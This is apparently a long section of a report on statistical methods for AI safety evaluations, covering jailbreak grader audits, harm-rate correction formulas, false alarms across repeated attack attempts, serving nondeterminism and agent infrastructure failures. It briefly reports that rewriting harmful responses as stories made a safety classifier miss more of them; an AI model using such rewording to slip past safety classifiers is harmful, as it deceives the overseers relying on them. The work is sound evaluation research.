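Studies usually settle disagreements between raters by discussion or by taking the majority of three labels, but neither method makes an ambiguous response clear. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses as safe, ambiguous or harmful and then reconciled their differences. Only 132 responses ended up with a clear label, and GPT-4o matched the label on 103 of those (78%).

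That 78% doesn't estimate GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary responses. The study deliberately picked many responses on which automated graders disagreed, which lowers the figure, and leaving out the ambiguous ones probably raises it.

Mistakes in the reference labels also distort the grader's apparent error rates, especially when harm is rare. In the 400-prompt test, about 40 responses are harmful and 360 harmless. If people label 3% of the harmless ones as harmful, the reference set will contain about 51 "harmful" responses. A perfect grader would flag only the 40 that are actually harmful, so its sensitivity would appear to be 79%. An evaluator who sees low sensitivity should therefore reread the apparent misses before attributing them to the grader.

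### Why three audits disagree

Recent audits of safety graders have reached very different conclusions. The most pessimistic is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which Leo Schwinn and colleagues ran five types of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. Human labelers rated the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the response wouldn't work.

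They then balanced the data so that half of the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful, which left 2,746 responses. On this set, four specialised graders did little better than chance. Changing the threshold for a harmful label wouldn't have helped much. One grader on Llama 3.1 8B scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

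The paper's numbers need some checking:

- It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is right, because the team labelled 2,370 responses and paid annotators labelled 4,272.
- It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are the wrong way round. The paper also says that labels become less common from 1 to 5, which fits a harmless majority.
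- It calls this split "relatively balanced", but there were more than three harmless responses for every harmful one.
- It puts the graders' average accuracy at 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

These slips don't change the main result, but the way the responses were selected affects what it means. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only responses that the StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful, because one attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them failed. As a result, every harmless response in the data is one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

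Selecting responses this way can make a good grader look little better than chance. In the example with 10,000 responses, suppose a second grader has the same overall error rates as the first and repeats 80% of its false alarms. Its accuracy over all the responses is 94.5%. Among the responses that the first grader flagged, however, the second grader wrongly flags 80% of the harmless ones. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones, its accuracy on a sample of these flagged responses that is half harmful and half harmless is 57.5%.

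The audit shows that about four in five of the StrongREJECT flags in this sample were wrong, and that a second grader would have caught few of those errors. This is worrying because StrongREJECT was the stricter of the two graders that Beyer and colleagues compared. But the audit doesn't show that graders are near chance on attack outputs in general, and it can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

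*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested two of the same graders on 100 responses that no grader had preselected. Half were harmful by majority vote of three annotators. The HarmBench classifier was right 83% of the time and Llama Guard 3 92%. Balanced data alone therefore can't explain the near-chance results.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 responses from the validation set for the HarmBench classifier, which also includes outputs from many attacks. The reference label was again the majority vote of three annotators, and it was "harmful" for about 270 responses (45%). Gao reports precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) and sensitivity. The specificities and harm rates below are calculated from the published counts.

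| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harm rate according to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6% | 99% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so their low sensitivity is weak evidence about larger graders. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers built the set to validate it. Even so, the table shows that a grader can be almost useless and still have high specificity, as Qwen 2.5 3B did because it rarely flagged anything.

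*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. Two experts labelled 700 responses drawn at random from 32,491, again including the outputs of many attacks. The experts agreed with each other 93.4% of the time, and three large language models agreed with them 88.5% to 97.1% of the time.

The graders in *GuidedBench* had an easier task. For each request, they received a list of about four specific pieces of information that a harmful answer would contain and checked whether each was present, so they didn't have to decide what "harmful" means. This probably explains much of the high agreement, but the list can't capture harm that its writers didn't anticipate.

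The three audits also use different measures. A grader that labelled every response harmless would be right 50% of the time on Schwinn and colleagues' balanced data and 55% of the time on Gao's. In *GuidedBench*, the average score across ten attacks was about 13%. If 13% of responses were labelled harmful on a yes/no scale, the same grader would be right about 87% of the time.

These results are compatible because graders do well on randomly sampled responses with specific criteria, but badly on responses that have already fooled a similar grader. To correct a harm rate, an evaluator needs the grader's error rates for the full set of responses. The sampling in *GuidedBench* is therefore the best example to follow, but with sensitivity and specificity reported instead of raw agreement.

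### Correcting the harm rate

Let $\pi$ be the true harm rate, $p$ the rate according to the grader, $s_e$ its sensitivity and $s_p$ its specificity. The grader's harmful labels consist of the harmful responses it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

$$p = s_e\,\pi + (1-s_p)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models used as graders.

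Suppose the grader in the 400-prompt test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Of the 40 harmful responses, it catches 32. Of the 360 harmless ones, it wrongly flags 18. It therefore reports 50 harmful responses, a rate of 12.5%, and the formula recovers the true rate:

$$\frac{0.125 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.075}{0.75} = 0.10$$

The grader misses a fifth of the harmful responses but still overstates the harm rate here, because there are nine times as many harmless responses that it could mislabel. The two kinds of error would cancel at a true harm rate of 20%, and above that the grader would understate the rate.

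The formula gives a negative answer when the grader reports a rate below its own false alarm rate, which is 5% for a grader with a specificity of 0.95. Evaluators usually replace the negative answer with zero, but a zero doesn't mean the model is harmless.

In an extreme case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, the grader flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction could have recovered those defects from the grader's labels, because its sensitivity to them was zero.

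Low harm rates make the corrected score unreliable well before that point. Suppose the true rate is 1%, the sensitivity 80% and the specificity 99%. The grader will then flag 1.8% of responses. An evaluator who estimates the specificity at 98.5% will get a corrected rate of 0.4%, while an estimate of 99.5% will give 1.6%. Measuring the specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 human labels on harmless responses. For a model that rarely produces harmful responses, it is often cheaper to have people read every flagged response and a sample of the others.

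### How much wider the interval becomes

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. If people have labelled $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless responses, separate from the $n$ responses in the test, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1}}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is the sampling error of the test, assuming independent responses. The other two reflect uncertainty about the grader's specificity and sensitivity. The denominator magnifies all three. Its square root, $s_e + s_p - 1$, is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to harm.

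In the 400-prompt test, *J* is 0.75. Even if the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, correcting the score would raise the standard error from 1.7 to 2.2 percentage points. If the evaluator instead estimates those rates from 200 further responses by the same model, which people have labelled as 20 harmful and 180 harmless, the standard error becomes 3.2 points and the 95% interval runs from 3.8% to 16.2%.

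| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Grader's labels, uncorrected (2.5 points too high) | 1.7 points |
| Corrected, with error rates known exactly | 2.2 points |
| Corrected, with error rates estimated from 200 human labels | 3.2 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 2.1 points |
| Human and grader labels combined | 1.8 points |

The 200 human labels alone give a more precise answer than the corrected score does. Grading more responses wouldn't change this, because even with an unlimited number the corrected score would still have a standard error of 2.3 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven graders they tested there was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task.

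The last row of the table uses a method called *PPI++*, a version of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the harm rate in the human labels and adjusts it according to how the grader's rate in the full test differs from its rate on the labelled responses:

$$\hat\pi = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of labelled responses that people called harmful, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance. If the grader is useless, the best weight is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula has no weight that can reduce the grader's influence.

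The formula's main advantage is that its labels can be reused. PPI++ needs labels for a random sample of the current model's responses, but sensitivity and specificity can be estimated from an older labelled set with a different harm rate. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected score is still unbiased in that case, as long as the grader's error rates haven't changed.

Both the number and the mix of labels matter. At a harm rate of 10%, most of the uncertainty about the grader comes from its specificity, so harmless responses are more useful to label. Labelling 100 of each kind gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Using a rule from Lee and colleagues, the split would be about 156 harmless and 44 harmful responses, which gives 3.1 points. Labelling 2,000 responses at random instead of 200 would reduce the standard error to 2.3 points, close to the 2.2 that remain when the grader's error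 rates are known.

With few labels, the variance formula can underestimate uncertainty. For example, if a grader catches all 20 harmful responses in a sample, the formula gives its sensitivity a standard error of zero. Lee and colleagues therefore add one success and one failure to the counts before estimating each error rate.

Another option is to simulate the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments in peer reviews were similar, then repeated its correction 10,000 times. Each time, it redrew the grader's sensitivity and specificity, as well as whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related. It used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

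### When error rates differ between models

The interval is only valid if the error rates apply to the responses in the test. They often depend on the tested model.

A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still make the comparison between them unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true harm rate of 50% and the grader is right about 80% of each model's responses. For one model, it flags 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured harm rate is 46%. For the other, it flags 90% of the harmful responses and 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%.

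Such differences can arise from a model's behaviour or its writing style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite responses as stories, the share of harmful responses that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%, although a human annotator gave the rewritten responses the same labels as before.

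Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can enlarge a false difference between them. Suppose both models have a true harm rate of 10% on the 400-prompt test, but the grader's specificity is 95% for the first and 90% for the second. The measured harm rates are then 12.5% and 17%. If the evaluator uses a specificity of 95% for both, the corrected rates are 10% and 16%. The false difference grows from 4.5 points to 6 because the formula divides it by *J*.

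Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much more serious case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate based on uncorrected labels from the grader, Mistral Large. After correction with shared error rates, it appeared 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49).

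The grader's *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so an evaluator who had measured it for each model would have seen the problem. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula with separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful.

A shared correction can mislead even when a check finds no clear difference in *J*. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference between the two models' values, and their true accuracies were almost equal. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The safest approach is to collect human labels for every model in a comparison, but this loses much of the reduction in human labeling that made the formula attractive.

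### Multiplying by precision

Schwinn et al. and Gao both recommend a simpler correction, which is to multiply the reported harm rate by the grader's precision. In the 400-prompt test, the grader flags 50 responses (12.5%), and 32 of them are harmful, so its precision is 64%. The corrected rate is 12.5% × 0.64, or 8%.

This is the share of responses that the grader correctly flagged as harmful. It leaves out the eight harmful responses that the grader missed, so it is a lower bound on the true rate of 10%. How much it leaves out depends on the grader. In Gao's data, where the true rate was 45%, the method lowers the HarmBench classifier's estimate from 53% to 44%, which is close to the true rate. It also lowers Phi-3.5-mini's estimate from 36% to 29% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 8.4% to 7.9%, which moves both further from the true rate. Gao acknowledges that the method can't fix low sensitivity.

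Precision also depends on the harm rate, even when sensitivity and specificity don't. The grader in the example has a precision of 14% when 1% of the responses are harmful, 64% when 10% are, and 91% when 40% are. An evaluator therefore shouldn't apply a precision figure from one model or attack to another.

One practical advantage of the method is that people only need to read flagged responses. It becomes a full correction if they also read a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the example, 8 of the 350 unflagged responses are harmful, or 2.3%. Unflagged responses make up 87.5% of the total, so this adds about 2 percentage points to the 8%, giving 10%. The evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about error rates on other models.

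### Counting any flagged attempt as a success

False alarms accumulate when one flagged response among several attempts is enough for a success. If the model never produces anything harmful and the grader wrongly flags each response with probability $f$, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

| False alarm rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
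|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

If a grader has a specificity of 95%, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 40% of items after ten attempts at each. With 10,000 attempts, the most that Schwinn and colleagues allowed, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would make a false success almost certain.

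In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a grader tends to make the same mistake on similar responses. If the 5% came entirely from a tenth of the items, each with a false alarm rate of 50%, only about 10% of items would show a false success after ten attempts. The table therefore shows what can happen, and an evaluator shouldn't use it to correct a score.

Schwinn and colleagues found that the grader's false alarms could change the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, an attack that relied on very many attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once each rate was multiplied by the grader's precision. This correction probably lowers that attack's rate too much, since an item with several flagged responses counts as a success if even one of them is genuine.

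One suggestion is to collect several flagged responses per item instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are genuine and the errors are independent, five flags will include at least one genuine success 71% of the time. But if the model never complies with a request, every flag on that item is false, and collecting more of them only makes the error look more convincing. Having a person read the flagged responses avoids this problem.

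Repetition also produces genuine successes, so comparing an attack with plain repetition helps separate the attack's effect from the effect of trying many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2, and the grader flagged at least one response for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study had reported 88% for its strongest attack on the same model, with a similar number of attempts but a different grader. That study's rate for a single response to the unaltered prompts was 31%.

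Even this comparison can favour the attack if the attack makes the grader less accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks that confuse the tested model may cause it to produce more made-up or meaningless answers, which graders sometimes label as successes. Evaluators then have to estimate the false alarm rate from human labels on the attack's outputs, since a rate measured on ordinary responses would be too low.

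## Variation from serving software and hardware

The infrastructure that runs the model can change a harm rate even with greedy decoding, because the probabilities that the sampler compares depend slightly on how the system does its arithmetic.

### Why greedy outputs differ

Computers store fractions in floating-point formats, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each addition to fit. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. In this invented example, a computer keeps three digits and scores each token by adding three numbers.

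| Token | Numbers to add | Exact total | First two added first | Last two added first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 100, 0.4, 0.4 | 100.8 | 100 | 101 |
| "Sure" | 0.3, 0.4, 100 | 100.7 | 101 | 100 |

"Sorry" should win narrowly, but "Sure" wins if the computer adds the first two numbers first. Rounding removes a small number when it is added to 100 on its own, but if the two small numbers are added together first, their sum is large enough to change the result.

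BF16, a 16-bit format that many servers use, keeps only two to three decimal digits, so the order of addition can change a total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if 0.0016 is added to 1 and then 0.0027 is added. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same total both ways.

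A single token score takes thousands of additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among its cores. Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of these additions to thread scheduling, meaning which parallel tasks happen to run first. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He argued that this common explanation is mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results.

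According to Thinking Machines, the main cause is batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Each core can compute whole sums in a large batch, but when a batch is too small to keep every core busy, the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores on a busy server and a quiet one. The server would give identical outputs for an identical set of requests, but an evaluator can't see or control what other users send.

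Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that, like batch size, reusing stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same beginning changes the order of additions. They also found one case where thread timing does matter. When two tokens have exactly equal scores, the serving program LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel threads happen to return.

### From a rounding error to a different response

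A rounding difference changes the token chosen by greedy decoding only if it exceeds the gap between the two most probable tokens. In one BF16 run by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. It defines the margin as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At about 1% of token positions, the margin was below 0.1, which means the top token was at most 11% more probable than the runner-up. Switching GPU type in BF16 typically shifted the margin by 0.063.

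The measurements suggest that such a shift changes the chosen token very roughly 0.3% of the time. At that rate, 26% of 100-token responses and 95% of 1,000-token responses would diverge somewhere. This fits Cooper and colleagues' results for three small models on mathematics and science questions. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of the questions produced different text on at least two of three GPU types. On a single GPU, up to 25% of repeated responses differed because the batches had changed.

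Once two responses differ by one token, the model continues each from different text, so they can become very different. Thinking Machines gave the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

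A change in the text usually doesn't change the safety label. In the phishing example, where the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 and "Sure" 0.3, the margin is 0.85, or 13 times the typical shift between GPUs. Greedy decoding would therefore open with "Sorry" on almost any server. With only two possible openings, a typical shift could reverse the choice only if the leading token had a probability below about 51.6%. Sampling at temperature 1 would pick "Sure" 30% of the time. Serving nondeterminism thus affects far fewer items than sampling does, although a near-tie later in the response can still change the label.

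### Changes in benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware setups, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in their abstract is a standard deviation, given as 9.15 percentage points in the results table, rather than the gap between the best and worst setup.

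| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The range must have been much wider than nine points, because twelve scores with that standard deviation span at least 17.5 points. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so scores move in steps of 3.3 points and the range was at least 20 points.

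The figure is still a poor guide to safety tests. It is the largest in the table, and it equals the standard deviation that 30 coin tosses would produce. It is also imprecise because it comes from only twelve setups. Its 95% interval is roughly 6.5 to 15.5 points, so the true value may well be lower. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which gives rounding errors many more chances to change the text than they have in a short refusal. A typical safety test also has hundreds of items. The MATH500 results for the two ordinary chat models, with standard deviations just under one point, are probably a closer comparison.

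Yuan and colleagues also found that token probabilities varied more with smaller batches and somewhat more on A100 GPUs than on L40S GPUs. Using four GPUs instead of two increased the variation on the L40S but not consistently on the A100. None of these patterns were clear in accuracy, since many changes in probability don't change which token the model picks, and many changed tokens don't affect the answer.

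They also claim that rounding makes results less stable when the sampler is random, but their evidence is mixed. At temperature 0.7, with 16 runs per question on AIME'24, the standard deviation across setups for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. Rounding has almost no effect in FP32, so most of the variation in both formats probably came from sampling. With 64 runs, BF16 varied less than FP32. On MATH500, BF16 varied more for all four models, but the standard deviation never exceeded 0.6 points.

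The effects should be small in this case. A shift of 0.063 in the phishing example changes the probability of "Sorry" from 70% to about 71% or 69%, which hardly affects an average over many responses. With greedy decoding, the same shift can completely reverse the result on an item near a tie. An evaluator who samples several responses per item therefore has less reason to worry about rounding than one who relies on a single greedy response.

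### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines' remedy is *batch-invariant* computation, in which the software adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires new versions of normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). With these changes, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical.

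Batch-invariant software is slower. A test of 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to the attention step. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an implementation of the method in the serving program SGLang.

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same output on another type of GPU or another software version. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model's weights in 16 bits but doing the calculations in FP32, which makes reversals rare. Cooper and colleagues keep the order of additions the same across GPU types for the matrix multiplications in most of the model. In their tests, only one question still produced different text on different GPUs, because the attention step on one GPU type added numbers in a different order.

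All of these methods require control of the server, so an evaluator who tests a commercial model through its provider's interface can't use them. They also don't make a greedy score more representative, because when refusal and compliance are nearly tied, the choice between them is still arbitrary. The methods mainly help with controlled comparisons, where an evaluator who changes the system prompt and sees a different response can be sure that the server's load didn't cause the difference.

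### Batch size and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety labels. It combines four studies by an independent researcher. The studies use greedy decoding and compare labels for the same prompt under different batch conditions. The safety prompts cover harmful requests, jailbreaks and social bias, and the capability prompts cover knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

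In the initial study of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.51% of safety labels changed with the batch condition, compared with 0.14% of capability labels, so safety behaviour seemed more than three times as sensitive to it. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 candidate flips by hand and judged only 17 (27%) to be real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as compliance.

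Kadadekar reports a corrected rate of roughly 0.16%. Multiplying 0.51% by 17/63 gives 0.14%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both values are close to the uncorrected rate for capability labels. Much of the apparent difference between the safety and capability rates may therefore be due to the automated scorer's difficulty with refusals.

A larger study of 15 models supports that reading. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, and the share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. These rates come from automated pattern matching without human review, so they probably include many false flips too. If only 27% of the flips behind the 2.39% rate were real, that rate would fall to about 0.6%.

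The share of responses whose text changed predicted which models were fragile, with a correlation of 0.91, but the type of safety training did not. Some correlation is inevitable because a label can't change unless the text does. Still, an evaluator can check with little effort how often a model's text changes before running a full test of its labels.

The table applies these rates to the 400-prompt test, assuming flips are equally likely in either direction. The rate for sampling comes from the test's 40 borderline items.

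| Source of the flips | Items that change label between two runs | Typical change in harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 20 | 1.1 points |
| Batch size, most fragile of the 15 models | 10 | 0.8 points |
| Batch size, after human review | 0.6 | 0.2 points |

Across the 15 models, 159 labels flipped from compliance to refusal and 81 flipped the other way, so flips don't always cancel out. If all the flips in the most fragile model had gone in the same direction, its harm rate would have moved by 2.4 points.

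Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. The test found no overall effect, but it could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, far larger than any effect batch size had produced. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe behaviour. Server records confirmed that requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases, so this study does not settle the question.

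In the last study, Kadadekar took 55 cases whose labels had changed before and ran them again on an H100 GPU with the serving program vLLM. The standard software changed 22 labels, but no labels or text changed with batch-invariant computation. This is strong evidence that the order of additions caused these flips. Kadadekar selected the cases for their instability, so 22 out of 55 isn't an estimate of how often ordinary prompts flip.

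The evidence is also limited because the models are small, a single reviewer judged the 63 candidates, and none of the tests used random sampling. The main tests used FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds more finely than BF16, so flips could be more common on servers that use BF16. Larsen's flip rates at temperature zero were much higher, but they cover five runs per prompt and include the grader's inconsistency.

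### Serving programs and hidden defaults

The choice of inference engine, the program that serves the model, can have a much larger effect than batch size. Pape and colleagues ran five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines and compared the engines with a reference implementation, Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the GPU, numerical format, prompts and requested decoding settings the same, and ran one request at a time.

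The biggest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Engine | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.5% |
| vLLM | 78.3% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% |
| SGLang | 78.2% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% |

Rounding explains little of this. By default, Ollama penalises tokens that have already appeared, which hurts a model that has to repeat numbers while it reasons. Turning the penalty off raised Ollama's score by 11.7 points. Ollama and LMDeploy also put an extra start-of-text token before the prompt. Removing that token raised Ollama's score by 7.4 points and brought LMDeploy level with the other engines. Ollama's two gains add up to more than its gap from the reference, so the effects must overlap.

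Under this report's definitions, a repetition penalty is part of the sampler and an extra token is part of the prompt wording. Most of the 16.6 points therefore counts as sampler and prompt variation, even though the evaluator changed only the engine. When Pape and colleagues tested individual features that affect rounding, scores changed by zero to 3.5 points. The largest change was equivalent to seven questions on GPQA, a science test with 198 questions.

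Hidden defaults can bias the whole score, whereas the effects of rounding partly cancel across items. Rerunning the evaluation doesn't reveal this bias. Pape and colleagues ran each setup with 12 random seeds, and most engines gave the same GSM8K score every time. An evaluator who used only Ollama and estimated uncertainty from reruns would have concluded that the score had no uncertainty. The gap between engines also remained at temperature 0.7.

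The choice of inference engine can affect safety scores too. On the jailbreak test JailbreakBench, the attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted the attacks. Pape and colleagues investigated causes only for mathematics and science questions, so this difference could come from hidden defaults, rounding or both. An evaluator can find out by saving the exact tokens that reach the model, setting every decoding option explicitly and repeating the comparison.

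### When the tested system has changed

Some changes on a server alter what the evaluation measures, so treating them as random variation would be misleading:

- **Quantization** changes the model's stored numbers, not just the order in which the server adds them. Kadadekar reports that its effects in related tests were much larger than those of batch size, and recommends checking it first.
- **Silent updates** replace the model or its instructions under the same name. Responses collected before and after an update measure two different systems.
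- **Provider routing** sends requests for one model to several hosting companies, which may use different engines or numerical formats. If the router picks a host at random for each request, the differences between hosts will look like randomness in the model.
- **Added safety filters** block some requests or responses before the user sees an answer. The harm rate then describes the model and the filter together, which is correct for a claim about the product but not for a claim about the model.

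Pape and colleagues recommend recording the host selected for every routed request, and any fingerprint the provider returns to identify its current system. Without these records, evaluators can use the size of a change to guess its cause. When Kadadekar tested 15 models, varying the batch size changed at most 2.39% of any model's safety labels. If a tenth of the labels change between two greedy runs on a commercial service, and grader inconsistency has been ruled out, an update or a different host is a more likely cause than rounding. This comparison is rough, since Kadadekar didn't test large commercial models.

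The current date can also cause variation. Cooper and colleagues found that the chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts it into the prompt. When a set of runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of the responses differed between GPUs that would otherwise have produced the same text. This looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant.

### Time limits, memory and tool failures

In an agent evaluation, the model works in a computing environment where it runs commands, installs software and reads the results. The environment can therefore change the score even if the model's token probabilities stay the same. The 2026 measurements come from capability tests, mostly versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

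According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource allowances and found a six-point gap in scores. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the time and memory limits raised scores by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that agents solved reliably when they had enough time. Installing software, waiting for a slow model server and retrying failed requests all count toward the same time limit as solving the task, so a busy server can lower an agent's score even if the model generates the same tokens.

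Tool failures have a similar effect. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) randomly rejected 10% or 30% of an agent's tool calls to imitate network and service errors. Even the 10% rate noticeably lowered performance at every level of difficulty. At that rate, an agent that makes ten calls has a 65% chance of at least one failure, so long tasks are affected most.

Agent scores vary from run to run even without deliberate failures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 runs on a set of software repair tasks. The standard deviation of a single-run score was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. That figure includes the effects of both rounding and any variation in the environment, so it can't be attributed to the model server alone.

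Infrastructure failures can make a model look safer than it is in a safety test. Suppose an agent would complete 40% of a set of harmful tasks, but the infrastructure fails in 27% of runs, regardless of the task. If the evaluator counts the failed runs as harmless, the measured harm rate falls to 29%. Excluding them gives the correct 40%, but only because the failures are unrelated to the outcome. If long harmful tasks fail more often than short ones, excluding the failed runs also makes the harm rate too low.

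*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) discarded about 27% of Terminal-Bench trials because of errors such as crashed environments and interrupted service. It kept trials in which the agent ran out of time, and in 11.8% of those the agent had already completed the task. A timeout therefore doesn't prove that an agent failed or, in a safety test, that it did no harm, so the grader has to inspect the state in which the agent left the environment.

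*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure, sets rules for handling failed runs. If the environment fails before the agent starts, the evaluator repeats the run without scoring the failed attempt. Once the agent starts, timeouts and crashes count, and an agent that damages its own environment doesn't get another attempt. If the damage prevents grading, the agent scores zero. A safety test would need to change that last rule, because a zero would record a destructive agent as harmless.

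Faults in the tasks can also change scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and notes that environments drift as the outside software they depend on changes. Fixing the defects raised scores by up to 12 points, so old and new scores are not comparable, though the ranking of 19 agents barely changed.

Terminal-Bench version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, a limit set after calibration runs with ample resources, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time. Its version numbers show which old results remain usable. If the tasks, tools or resource limits change, evaluators have to run the agents again. If only the grading changes, they can regrade the stored runs, and if only the documentation changes, they can keep the old scores.

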